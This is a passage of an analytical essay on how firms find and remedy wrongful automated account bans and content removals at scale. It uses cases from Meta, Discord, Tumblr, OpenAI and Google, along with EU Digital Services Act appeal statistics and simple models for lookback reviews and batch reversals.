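# Remedying harm after automated systems make mistakes at scale

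## What it means to remedy an automated error

Companies and governments use software to close accounts, take down posts, stop benefit payments and delete data, often without a person reviewing the individual case. Some of those actions are mistakes. Remedying an automated error means finding the people it affected, undoing what the software did, compensating them for what can't be undone, and telling them what happened.

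In one ordinary case, Instagram banned a former teacher from London in May 2025, accusing him of breaching its policy on child sexual exploitation. The man, whom the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* calls Ryan, spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the account in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and admitted by email that he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Instagram's owner, Meta, about the case, Instagram banned him again, and so did Facebook. Facebook restored his account two days later, but his Instagram account was still blocked when the BBC published. Meta would not comment, so nobody outside the company can say exactly what part software played, though Instagram describes AI as central to its content review.

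Ryan needs his account back, and he needs someone to withdraw the accusation in terms he can show to others, because he was afraid the police would come to his door. Other users in the same position had different needs. Yassmine Boussihmed, who had spent five years building a following for her dress shop in Eindhoven, lost clients, and restoring her login does not compensate her for that loss. A 21-year-old in Texas got her account back but never learned which post had caused the trouble. Meta told Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, that it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not ask for another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026).

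A firm can restore someone's access, return their data, clear their name, compensate them for lost income or explain the error, and it can do any one of these without the others. Lawyers have started to itemise what people have lost. In *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*, Dawson (2026) reports that the artist Emma Shapiro's claim covers her archive, audience, professional visibility and space for public debate. The case is still in dispute.

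### Four terms

A **wrongful action** is a ban, removal, refusal or deletion that neither the operator's own rules nor the law justified. Engineers would call it a false positive. Ryan's first ban was one, by Instagram's own admission. The definition deliberately excludes correct applications of a harsh rule, which may be unfair but are grounds for a complaint about the rule itself. Some cases are harder to classify. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted such material, closing the accounts may have been right at the time, and the wrong was keeping her out afterwards.

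A **mass error** is many wrongful actions with one common cause. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) describes one example, a software bug that caused roughly 8,200 mistaken bans on the chat platform. A common cause is hard to establish from outside the company. In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained of wrongful Meta bans, which the OECD's incident monitor logged as a single incident, *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (OECD, 2025). Meta admitted a fault affecting Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. Without Meta's internal records, nobody can tell whether those bans were one mass error, several, or many unrelated mistakes.

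An **unrestored error** is a wrongful action that the operator could reverse but has not. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, told CTV News (*Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*) that he appealed as soon as Instagram disabled his business account. He said Instagram told him to expect an answer in one to two days, but about 130 days later he had heard nothing. Meta may still dispute that the ban was wrong.

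An **irreversible loss** is harm that remains after an error is reversed. In October 2026 an automated security system at Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, a protest group, at the height of its nationwide demonstrations and during its early-voting push before the midterm elections. Meta apologised, and the group had full access again by 5:33 that afternoon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), but the group could not recover the hours it had lost.

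Delay turns reversible harm into irreversible harm. In Santa Monica Daily Press' *How One LA Small Business Defeated Meta's Algorithm* (2026), the owner of a Los Angeles small business recounts that Meta reinstated its account after 155 days. Reinstatement could not make up for the five months the business had gone without it.

### Why automation changes the problem

People make these mistakes too. Meta says its newer AI tools make 13% fewer of them than its human staff, and that older tools were responsible for the five bans the New York Times raised with it. Even if both claims are true, automated errors need different treatment from human ones because they occur in a different pattern.

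A tired moderator makes scattered mistakes, but a badly set classifier (a program that sorts content or accounts into permitted and forbidden) makes the same mistake on every similar case until somebody changes it. An appeal offers little protection if a similar model decides it, and Meta said in March 2026 that it would give AI more of the work of both judging accounts and handling appeals. The repetition does have one advantage for victims, because a firm that finds the fault can, in principle, search for everyone it affected.

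Speed also matters. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea from the study of industrial accidents that small failures spread when the steps of a process are tightly linked. A model's output can pass through several automated steps and become a decision that is hard to reverse before anyone has looked at it. In the No Kings case, Meta's automated review caught the mistake after about an hour, which would usually be quick but was too slow for a protest.

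Some victims of an automated error never find out about it. In November 2026, the journalist Jo Elvin noticed that her Instagram Stories, which used to draw at least 10,000 views, were getting around 800. She assumed that she had become boring. She learned that Instagram had restricted her account only when she asked Meta's AI help tool, which said that a Story from 30 July had supposedly promoted drug use. All she could find from that day were pictures from a film set, and she had to appeal the decision before she could see the post in question (Elvin, 2026, *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth*). A remedy that waits for complaints will miss many of the people it is for, because users are not told about a quiet restriction as they are about a ban.

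Then there is volume. If a system takes 10 million actions and 0.1% of them are wrong, the number of wrongful actions is

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000,

which means 10,000 people if each action falls on a different person. Cut the error rate by 13% and 8,700 remain. It also matters what the percentage is a percentage of. Imagine instead that software scans 10 million accounts, that 10,000 of them really break the rules, and that it catches every one while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the innocent. It will ban 10,000 guilty users and 9,990 innocent ones. The same 0.1% now means that half of all bans are wrongful.

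Numbers like these make it harder to rely on the usual legal remedies, which are to review each case or cancel every decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an analysis of how American courts should review government use of AI, considers both. Reviewing claims one at a time may not be enough when the fault is systematic. But setting aside every decision made by a flawed system, such as the paper's hypothetical AI that handles masses of claims, could affect millions of beneficiaries, many of whom the flaw never touched, and leave them in limbo while the agency starts again.

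### Recourse, repair, reparation and prevention

The most useful map of possible responses comes from Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. They separate four:

- **Recourse** halts the harm, whether the responsible party or the harmed one does the halting.
- **Repair** corrects the harm, with the aim of returning the harmed party to a prior state.
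- **Reparation** compensates for the harm.
- **Prevention** heads off the harm before it occurs.

In the case of Hanson's business, stopping the deletion of her data would be recourse. Giving back the account with its posts, standing and nearly one million followers would be repair, or restoration in more everyday language. Compensating her for the lessons she could not sell would be reparation. Correcting whatever misjudged her account would be prevention, which would help her only if the system judged her again.

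In machine learning, "recourse" usually means the steps a person can take to change a decision, as when a refused borrower pays off a debt and reapplies. Recourse in that sense couldn't help Ryan, who had broken no rule and so had nothing to change. Hopkins and colleagues use the word more broadly. They leave recognition of the harm off their list because, they argue, it has to come before any redress, even if someone other than the party at fault recognises it. This seems right, and it shows why Elvin's situation is so awkward, since none of the four could begin until she happened to ask. The list also has no separate category for an explanation, which many banned users want as much as anything.

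Hopkins and colleagues built the typology conceptually, by comparing how different fields use overlapping terms and matching those that do the same job. For instance, they matched "reparation" in the literature on justice after political conflict with "compensation" for consumers. They list the lack of interviews, surveys or fieldwork among their limitations. The four categories are therefore a good account of what a remedy could be, but they aren't evidence of what victims ask for or get. Other researchers have started from incidents instead. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 of them in *What Comes After Harm?*. Popchanovska and colleagues drew on 9,705 incident entries, each represented by one media article, and found that they needed a category called "Avoidance & Denial", which a purely conceptual account of redress would probably have missed.

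Repair also has a conceptual weakness, because it assumes a prior state worth returning to, and people's lives move on in the meantime. If software wrongly turned a student away, telling her a year later that she may now reapply does little to repair the harm. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), which cites the typology, argues for attention to the futures that a decision closed off as well as the outcome it produced. Its proposals include second chances and help with re-entering a path that an earlier recommendation displaced.

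### When several firms supply one system

Hopkins and colleagues built the typology for what they call AI supply chains, in which one company provides the data, another the model and a third the product the public sees. They argue that redress depends on two conditions. It must be achievable, meaning technically, physically and legally possible, and there must be consensus, meaning that the necessary parties agree to it or somebody can effectively compel them.

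The Meta cases show that a single firm may have the means to repair an error but nobody with a reason to do it. Meta disabled the accounts of a man in Aberdeen on 4 June 2025 and rejected his appeal. Journalists raised his case on 3 July, and within hours he had his account back and an apology, according to Arise TV's *Meta AI under fire over vile child exploitation accusations*. Meta could evidently have made the repair at any time that month.

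Both conditions are harder to meet when several firms are involved. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a hospital where one company runs the electronic patient records, a second supplies software that transcribes doctors' speech into those records, and a third supplies a model that reads the records and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that works better on average but worse on a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The resulting small errors in the records make the sepsis warnings less reliable, and doctors respond less to some high-risk patients. Several hospitals drop the sepsis model, whose maker may not know that the speech company exists.

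Who can fix this depends on who owns what:

| Market | What becomes easier | What stays hard |
|---|---|---|
| One firm owns the whole chain | Repair, since the firm controls every component | Getting the firm to admit fault or pay; leaving is costly for hospitals |
| One firm owns the models, others the records and hospitals | Spotting a harmful update, since the records company sees both ends | Dropping one faulty model when the firm sells them as a bundle |
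| Many independent firms | Switching supplier; winning discounts or refunds | Tracing the cause; a new sepsis model may rely on the same speech software |

The example is invented, and real markets are messier than any of the three rows. But the problem it illustrates, which Hopkins and colleagues describe as a "nobody's fault" environment, has many real counterparts. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems and found that shifting responsibility was a standard defence. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that discrimination law did not apply to it because employers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected the argument, but the case remained unresolved. Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Pi and colleagues also found that harm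 spread across several firms was generally harder to contest than harm with one identifiable responsible party.

How much it matters who is to blame depends on the remedy. In the No Kings suspension, Meta's security system reacted to a tool from Anthropic's Claude that was reading profiles and posts at about four times the normal rate. Meta could lift the suspension without settling who was to blame. If the coalition wanted money for the lost afternoon, the parties would first argue about blame. Recourse and repair often require action only from the firm that controls the system, whereas reparation requires a firm to accept responsibility or a court to assign it.

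### Why the person harmed has a claim

Reparation rests on the idea of corrective justice, which holds that whoever wrongs another person owes that person repair of the resulting loss. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished a court's job of setting right a dispute between two parties from other officials' job of distributing benefits and burdens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that tort law, the branch of private law that deals with wrongs such as negligence and defamation, also makes the wrongdoer answerable to the person harmed. The injured person brings the claim and receives the damages.

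When the state punishes a firm, it brings the prosecution and receives the fine, so a regulator could fine a platform heavily over a mass error without any banned user receiving anything. A firm can also fix its system for future users without making restitution to those already harmed, and Pi and colleagues count the two as separate outcomes. If Meta retrained its classifier, for example, that would not compensate Ryan for two months under a false accusation.

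Economists of law treat liability mainly as a way of getting people to take the right amount of care, rather than as a debt for past harm. Societies reasonably decline to impose a 5 mph speed limit, for example, even though it could make life much safer. On this view, the question about 10,000 wrongful bans is whether a more careful system would cost more than it saved, and any payment to those banned is meant to make the operator take their losses into account. A believer in corrective justice would answer that an acceptable average does not address the complaint of the person wrongly banned. But the economists have a strong practical point, which is even stronger when there are 10,000 small losses. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1881 that lawsuits are a very expensive way of getting money to injured people.

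Corrective justice also fails to help many victims of automated errors because it repairs only wrongs, and an action that is wrong under a platform's own rules may not be a legal wrong. Tort law protects reputation and property, but it generally doesn't protect a person's interest in the continued availability of things and people they rely on. The owner of a social media account with 5,000 customers has an interest much like this. New AI rules have not obviously filled the gap. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reviews AI governance instruments, including measures from California, Washington and North Carolina, and identifies none in effect that would give the harmed claimant it considers an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, to challenge its role, or to have the error corrected.

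## Finding the error and everyone it affected

A firm can't reverse a mistake until somebody notices it, and often the first person to get its attention is someone with an audience. In November 2026 Google banned the account of Noah Dunnagan, a software developer, and told him that a bot might have created it. He lost his email, his photos and his coding tool. According to Ammon News' *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*, senior staff at Google spotted the error and reinstated him after he complained on X, and the chief executive promised better checks. Most banned users can't reach senior staff this way.

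### How mass errors come to light

Press inquiries work in much the same way. *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored*, by the Californian station ABC7 News, describes two users whom Meta had banned for child sexual exploitation and restored after the station asked about them. Another user, Peterson, had already appealed the ban on an account that she said held only cycling and ski-racing videos. Meta made that ban permanent within half an hour.

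Politicians can go to court over suspected errors. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his posts and that its translation tool had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about his opponent. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally, as Wallace reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026). Meta replied with a list of 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. It blamed technical errors and denied favouring anyone, but prosecutors doubted this because the errors differed between the candidates.

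Cases like these prove that an error happened, but they reveal little about how many other people it affected. To find that out, a firm has to look at its own figures, for example by watching for sudden changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* attributed a rise in appeals to a bug that had made the company enforce its spam rules too heavily. But appeals can also rise when every removal is correct. Meta's *Appealed content* gives the example of a spam attack, which leads to more removals and so to more appeals.

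Short faults are also easy to miss. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals during "a very brief period" at the end of 2025, while the rate of mistakes otherwise held steady. If such a bug doubled wrongful removals for three days of a 92-day quarter, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3%. A firm therefore needs daily counts to catch the bug, preferably for each rule and software version. Long faults can go unnoticed too, as the Discord bug that Washenko describes did for about two months.

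Outsiders have a harder time finding errors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million of these statements from the second half of 2025. TikTok's typically arrived 17.6 days after the decision and X's 30.9 days after. YouTube filed promptly, and its filings had a huge two-day spike in mid-November, but outsiders can't tell from the spike whether anything went wrong.

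Monitoring for sudden changes also can't catch an error that has always been there, such as a classifier mistaking a piece of regional slang for a threat since the day it went live. A random audit can, because it samples all decisions, including those that nobody complained about. Meta's *Precision* describes one version, in which reviewers re-examine a sample of the content that Meta acted against and label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third breaks ties. Precision is the share of actions that turn out to be correct.

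At the end of the first half of 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about 9% and 8% of the actions were wrong. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that about one removal in ten was a mistake, but also gave the more flattering figure that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both can be true because Meta leaves most posts alone, but the one-in-ten figure is the one that matters to somebody whose post has been removed. Neither figure covers whole accounts, which is what Ryan and Hanson lost.

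### What appeals leave behind

Suppose a firm relies on appeals alone to correct its mistakes. Let D be the number of actions it takes, e the wrongful share, a the share of wronged people who appeal, and s the chance that review corrects the error. The firm wrongs D × e people, and a fraction a × s of them get their position back. So

unrestored errors = D × e × (1 − a × s).

Suppose a firm takes a million automated actions and 2% of them are wrongful, so that it wrongs 20,000 people. If 30% of those people appeal and 70% of appeals succeed, 6,000 appeal and 4,200 win. The other 15,800 errors remain uncorrected, 14,000 because the victim never appealed and 1,800 because the appeal failed.

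Better reviewers can help only the 1,800. Even if they made no mistakes, 14,000 people would still be banned, so a firm that works only on improving appeal reviews is addressing the smaller part of the problem.

These inputs are illustrative, and a is particularly hard to observe because the firm would have to know who was harmed but did not appeal. Auditors could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of decisions, picking out those they judge wrong, and checking how many of the people affected had appealed.

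There are good reasons to expect a to be low. Some people never learn of the action, like Elvin with her restricted account, and others don't think a deleted comment is worth an appeal. Some can't appeal, because Meta's *Appealed content*, last updated in 2022, excludes violations with "extreme safety concerns", such as child exploitation imagery. Others give up. *AppealMod* (2023), a study of a tool for handling appeals, cites earlier research in which users compared the process to "speaking into a void".

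A mass error probably lowers s as well. Meta warns that it may not be able to review everything in busy periods, and a bug that bans thousands of people at once creates a busy period. There is also a growing risk that a similar model will decide the appeal and repeat the mistake. Wallace reports that by June 2026 large language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and that Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

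### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The calculation so far leaves out the people who deserved their bans, some of whom also appeal. If 5% of these 980,000 users appeal, they add 49,000 appeals. If reviewers reject all of those, the firm has 55,000 appeals and 4,200 reversals, so its reversal rate is about 7.6%, although its error rate is 2%.

Suppose that only 0.5% of the rightly sanctioned users appeal. The number of appeals falls to 10,900 and the reversal rate rises to 38.5%, but the moderation system is as accurate as before and the same 15,800 errors remain uncorrected. A high reversal rate can mean that the system is bad, its reviewers are generous, or rightly sanctioned users rarely appeal.

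The two rates can be far apart in practice. Trujillo and colleagues collected the precision that platforms reported to the EU for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025, and subtracting that precision from 100% gives the wrongful share. The reversal rates come from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an independent analysis of the same round of official reports.

| Platform | Wrongful share of automated actions | Share of decided appeals reversed |
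|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.4% | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 6.0% | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 13.7% (excluding advertisements) | 9.6% |

On these figures the order is exactly reversed, and the platform with the fewest errors has the highest reversal rate. Three platforms are too few to establish a pattern, but enough to show that reversal rate is a poor way to rank platforms. YouTube may get more hopeless appeals than the others. In those six months it suspended about 1.5 million users for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which was nearly all such suspensions by the platforms in the analysis.

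TikTok's European figures are hard to reconcile even with each other. It decided 15.4 million complaints and reversed 46.2% of them, or about 7.1 million. But it also reported that only 2.4% of its roughly 259 million own-initiative actions were wrongful, or about 6.2 million, so it appears to have corrected more mistakes than it made. Worldwide, it removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8%, twice the wrongful share it reported in Europe, and it excludes wrongful removals that were never found.

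There may be innocent explanations, since the complaints may include decisions from earlier months or by human moderators, and platforms define a complaint differently. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes the 97.6% precision figure as the share of automated decisions "later confirmed as accurate", which leaves it unclear who confirmed them or how. I would trust the reversals more than the precision figure, because a reversal is at least an action the platform took.

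*DSA Appeals* calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". Precision is in principle closer to an error rate, since it also covers people who never appealed, but platforms seem to measure it differently. Facebook reported 96% precision to the EU for automated moderation, while Meta now gives a figure of about 91% for all enforcement worldwide. YouTube reported that its automated systems caught 0.15% of violations in users' content but 99.96% in advertisements, a gap so large that Trujillo and colleagues question whether the figures are comparable.

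### The Commission's 165 million appeals

In February 2026 the European Commission reported that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million (*Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

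The fifty million reversals are good evidence that complaining works for a great many people, and they far exceed what any court could have ordered. The 30% figure applies only to decisions that users chose to contest, so it is not evidence that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. *50 million times right*, from heise online, comes close to that reading when it concludes that a significant portion of what platforms' systems flag turns out to be legitimate.

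It is also hard to say how many decisions they didn't contest. The EU's database held over 3.6 billion statements of reasons at the time, heise online reports, which would make 165 million appeals less than 5% of the total. But the database is missing many decisions, so the true share contested may be even smaller. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube's own reports listed about 30 million decisions to enforce its terms on users' content in the second half of 2025, while the database contained about 170,000.

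Some reversed decisions were correct when they were made. Meta's *Restored content* explains that the company sometimes removes posts because they link to a malicious site, then restores them once the link is safe.

Electron Libre interprets the same announcement as a sign that automated moderation has become stricter under the DSA. That may be right, but the number of reversals would also rise if more users learned they could appeal or if reviewers became more lenient. Distinguishing between these explanations also requires the number of decisions, the share that were wrongful and the share of victims who appeal.

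The Commission did not break down its total by platform, but the reports for the second half of 2025 suggest that a few firms account for most of it. Of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, *DSA Appeals* attributes 15.4 million to TikTok and about 83% to the four largest services, including TikTok. Leaving out TikTok lowers the overall reversal rate only from 39.1% to 35.5%, but rates varied widely between services. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions users complained about, Google Shopping 90.3% and YouTube 9.6%. Google Search, with 17.8 million complaints, disclosed no outcomes. These figures cover only the end of the Commission's two-year period, so the earlier mix may have been different.

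Overall averages also hide differences between kinds of decision. The Commission notes that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law, but its announcement does not give separate figures for lost accounts and hidden comments. On Facebook, an average across all removals would largely reflect automated spam filtering. Spam made up 10.9 million of the 23.8 million ordinary posts and other items that Facebook removed in the EU in those six months, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Software made over 99% of the spam removals but only 11% of the removals for violence and incitement.

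The underlying records are also uneven. The European Commission acknowledges that platforms' reports varied widely in format until the first standardised ones appeared in February 2026. KPMG compared the outside audits that the DSA requires and found that internal complaint handling was among the duties that received the most negative opinions.

### The lookback review

If appeals miss most victims, the firm has to find them itself. In a lookback review, it starts from the fault and identifies everyone affected.

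The firm first traces the error to a particular version of the software or a particular rule. It can do this only if its logs record which version and rule produced each action, when, and on what evidence. A wrong diagnosis will lead it to the wrong people. After the No Kings suspension, a Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he blamed a security system's reaction to a tool that was reading posts. If Meta had relied on the first explanation, it would have searched for accounts that posted too much, and could have missed everyone else whose tools had triggered the same security system.

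Next, the firm lists every action that the faulty version or rule caused between its launch and its repair, including indirect effects. If a wrongful removal put a mark on someone's record and that mark later led to a ban, the ban belongs on the list even though a different, sound rule imposed it.

The list will usually contain correct decisions as well as wrongful ones, so reviewers then check a random sample. Say they examine 2,000 actions and find 40 wrongful ones. The estimated error rate is 2%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

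1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points. If the list has 500,000 entries, the firm has probably wronged between 7,000 and 13,000 people. For large batches the margin depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so 2,000 checks tell the firm nearly as much about five million actions as about 500,000.

A single average can still mislead, because the accuracy of spam removals is a poor guide to the accuracy of removals for incitement. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that Meta estimates precision separately for each kind of violation, multiplies it by the number of actions of that kind, and adds up the results. But where a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader category, which could hide an error that mainly hit speakers of one small language. A lookback review should therefore take extra samples from any group that the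 fault might have hit harder.

Sampling estimates how many people were affected but doesn't identify them. To find them, the firm can run the corrected software over the whole list and have human reviewers check the cases where its result differs from the original. This is impossible if the firm has deleted the posts or accounts, so it should suspend deletion as soon as it suspects a fault.

Meta already does some of this. When it has removed many copies of the same post by mistake, one successful appeal restores them all. It also said in late 2025 that it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it was not still enforcing policies it had ended. Both practices reach people who never complained, though neither is a full search after a software fault. Government repayment programmes often depend on a similar search through old records.

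Nobody outside the firm can use public data to find the error and everyone it affected. The statements in the EU's database contain no personal information and don't identify particular posts or users. Meta also labels none of its decisions there as fully automated, although its own reports describe extensive automation.

### When to reverse a whole batch

Once the firm knows roughly what share of the actions in a batch were wrong, it could reverse the whole batch. This immediately lets back in everyone who was wrongly banned, but also everyone who deserved a ban.

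Let p be the wrongful share, H_w the harm of leaving one innocent account banned, and H_r the harm of restoring one rightly banned account. For each account in the batch, leaving the bans in place does an average harm of p × H_w, and lifting them does an average harm of (1 − p) × H_r. Lifting them is better when

p × H_w > (1 − p) × H_r,

which rearranges to

p > H_r / (H_r + H_w).

If leaving a wrongful decision in place is as bad as reversing a correct one, the firm should reverse the batch when more than half of its decisions are wrongful. If leaving an innocent person banned is four times as bad as restoring a guilty one, the threshold drops to 20%. For the batch with a 2% error rate, leaving a wrongful decision in place would have to be more than 49 times as bad as reversing a correct one. That might be true of hidden comments, where the worst result of restoring them is a bit of spam,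 but it would rarely be true of banned accounts.

A batch from a real bug may well have a much higher share of wrongful actions than 2%, because the lookback review has separated the actions the bug caused from the rest of the system's work. Careful tracing narrows the list, which makes it more likely that the firm can reverse all the actions on it together.

The firm can also review every case individually. If a review costs c per account and always gets the right answer, it is better than leaving all the bans in place or lifting them all when c is less than both p × H_w and (1 − p) × H_r. Suppose H_w is 10, H_r is 40 and 30% of the batch is wrongful. The average loss per account is 3 if the bans stay and 28 if they are lifted, so individual review is the best choice if it costs less than 3 per account.

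Reversing a whole batch of bans also readmits any dangerous accounts in it. Suppose 10,000 accounts have been banned, of which 6,000 are innocent and 4,000 are guilty. Of the guilty accounts, 3,960 belong to petty spammers and 40 to predators. Restoring a spammer does 1 unit of harm, the same as leaving an innocent person banned, while restoring a predator does 1,000. A firm that considered only spammers would reverse any batch in which more than 50% of the bans were wrongful, so it would reverse this one, where 60% were. That would do 43,960 units of harm to prevent 6,000.

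The formula gives the right answer for the batch as a whole if the firm includes the predators when it averages the harm. H_r is then about 11 and the threshold about 92%, so the batch stays banned. But that leaves 6,000 innocent people banned because of 40 dangerous ones, and it would be much better to split the batch. Say the firm sets aside for human review the 500 accounts with any sign of danger, 300 of which belong to innocent people. If all 40 predators are among those 500, the remaining 9,500 accounts belong to 5,700 innocent people and 3,800 spammers, and the firm should restore them.

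The objection still has some force, because splitting works only if the signs of danger are reliable. If the screening misses one predator, restoring the 9,500 is still right, with 5,700 units in favor and 4,799 against. If it misses two, restoring them does 5,798 units of harm and is narrowly wrong. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, a firm should not rely on reversing the whole batch, however many innocent people are in it.

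The firm also has to judge how large each harm is, and it isn't neutral. Restoring a predator's account brings the firm bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, while a wrongful ban mostly harms the person banned. A firm that chooses its own numbers will therefore tend to set H_r too high and H_w too low, so somebody outside the firm should be able to check them.

False accusations of child exploitation are the hardest case, because banning an innocent person and restoring a predator's account both do great harm. ABC7 News reports that Meta removed 600,000 accounts linked to predatory behaviour in a drive to protect teenagers. The share removed wrongly is unknown, but if it were 2%, the batch would contain 12,000 innocent people and 588,000 accounts that should stay removed, so Meta could not justify restoring them all. Reviewing each account for ten minutes would take 100,000 hours, or about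 56 people working for a year, which Meta could afford with last year's revenue of $201 billion.

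## Restoring accounts and content

After a reviewer decides that a ban was wrong, the firm still has to undo it, and that step can fail. At Discord in 2026, staff checked and cleared thousands of flagged accounts, but the accounts stayed banned.

### Discord's stuck bans

Discord compares the images its users upload with known harmful material. Systems like this usually reduce each picture to a short numerical fingerprint, then flag any picture whose fingerprint is close to one on a list of illegal images. They accept near matches because requiring an exact match would miss cropped or recoloured copies, but looser matching also flags more innocent pictures. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), Discord's system flagged chessboards, spreadsheets and game images, including screenshots of the grid in which Minecraft players store their belongings.

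Discord had planned for false matches. According to the company's statement in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, a match should only have paused the user's uploads while a member of the Trust and Safety team looked at the picture. Instead, a bug banned the account. The same bug stopped the ban from lifting automatically after a reviewer had cleared the user, so the ban "just stayed in place".

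Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* calls it hard to imagine that a reviewer decided a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. According to Discord, reviewers correctly cleared the accounts but their decisions had no effect, so hiring more reviewers would not have helped. Comparing the company's review records with its ban records every day probably would have. That check could have exposed the fault in May by finding accounts that reviewers had cleared but that were still banned.

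Instead it ran until July. Discord said the bug hit around 8,200 accounts between May and the start of July, plus 200 more over the following weekend. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the earlier group at about 8,000, so the total is between 8,200 and 8,400. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the last 200 bans finally got the company's attention. Discord's public explanation also began with those 200 and gave the larger number further down. If the company had reversed only the weekend's bans, nearly 98% of the victims would have stayed locked out.

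Discord fixed the bug, apologised, and said it had unbanned everyone affected. It did not say how it had identified them, though it could have found them by looking for accounts that reviewers had cleared but that were still banned. Windows Central points out that X users added a note to Discord's post disputing that everyone had been unbanned. Discord told anyone still having trouble to reply to its thread, which was little help to people without an X account.

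Some users may have needed more than restored access. Dellinger describes one who claimed that Discord had permanently suspended them for child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot. Lifting that suspension would not necessarily delete the accusation from Discord's records.

### Three quicker reversals

Discord's bans happened over about two months. If the bug began on 1 May and the bans were evenly spread, it affected roughly 130 accounts a day on a service with more than 200 million monthly users. Tumblr banned a similar number in a single afternoon in March 2026, and people noticed at once.

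*An automated moderation error left Tumblr users panicked* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that Tumblr's owner, Automattic, confirmed that a wave of bans covered fewer than 200 accounts and that many of the bans were mistakes. Emails to some users had cited an "internally-generated report" and said that automated means "may have been used". Automattic switched off the system, restored the wrongly flagged users, and apologised. Switching off a faulty system stops the harm immediately, even before anyone has diagnosed the fault, but it also lets through whatever the system was correctly catching. That's easier for Tumblr to accept than it would be for a firm whose only defence against fraud was the faulty system.

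Users also alleged that the bans fell disproportionately on trans women. Automattic acknowledged that trans users were among those wrongly flagged but said there was no evidence of a disproportionate effect, and it published no figures that would let anyone check. Users had some grounds for suspicion, because in 2022 Tumblr settled discrimination allegations with New York City's human rights commission over a 2018 ban on adult content, and the settlement required a review of its moderation algorithms. Restoring every account doesn't show which groups were most affected, and a firm that doesn't investigate this may relaunch the repaired system with the same bias.

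In June 2026, OpenAI reported on its status page that "an issue" had incorrectly suspended some accounts. The company restored access first, then worked through the effects on subscriptions and credits. This order was sensible because people shouldn't have to wait for a billing correction to get back to work. OpenAI later marked the incident as resolved, but didn't say how many accounts were affected or what caused the suspensions.

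Google's mistake in November 2026 has only one confirmed victim, a developer whose complaint on X reached senior staff. He was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, when he lost what he described as a secondary account. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email by using Google's AI products. According to Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, Google replied that the ban had nothing to do with AI usage and that its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had made a mistake. The developer got the account back within a day.

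| Case | Accounts affected | Time to fix | Who got accounts back | What the firm said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord, May–July 2026 | 8,200 to 8,400 | Up to two months for the earliest victims, days for the last | Everyone, according to Discord, though a note on X disputes it | Apology, numbers, dates and a description of the bug |
| Tumblr, March 2026 | Fewer than 200 banned, many of them wrongly | Days at most | Users whom Tumblr judged it had wrongly flagged | Apology, and a promise to improve the system |
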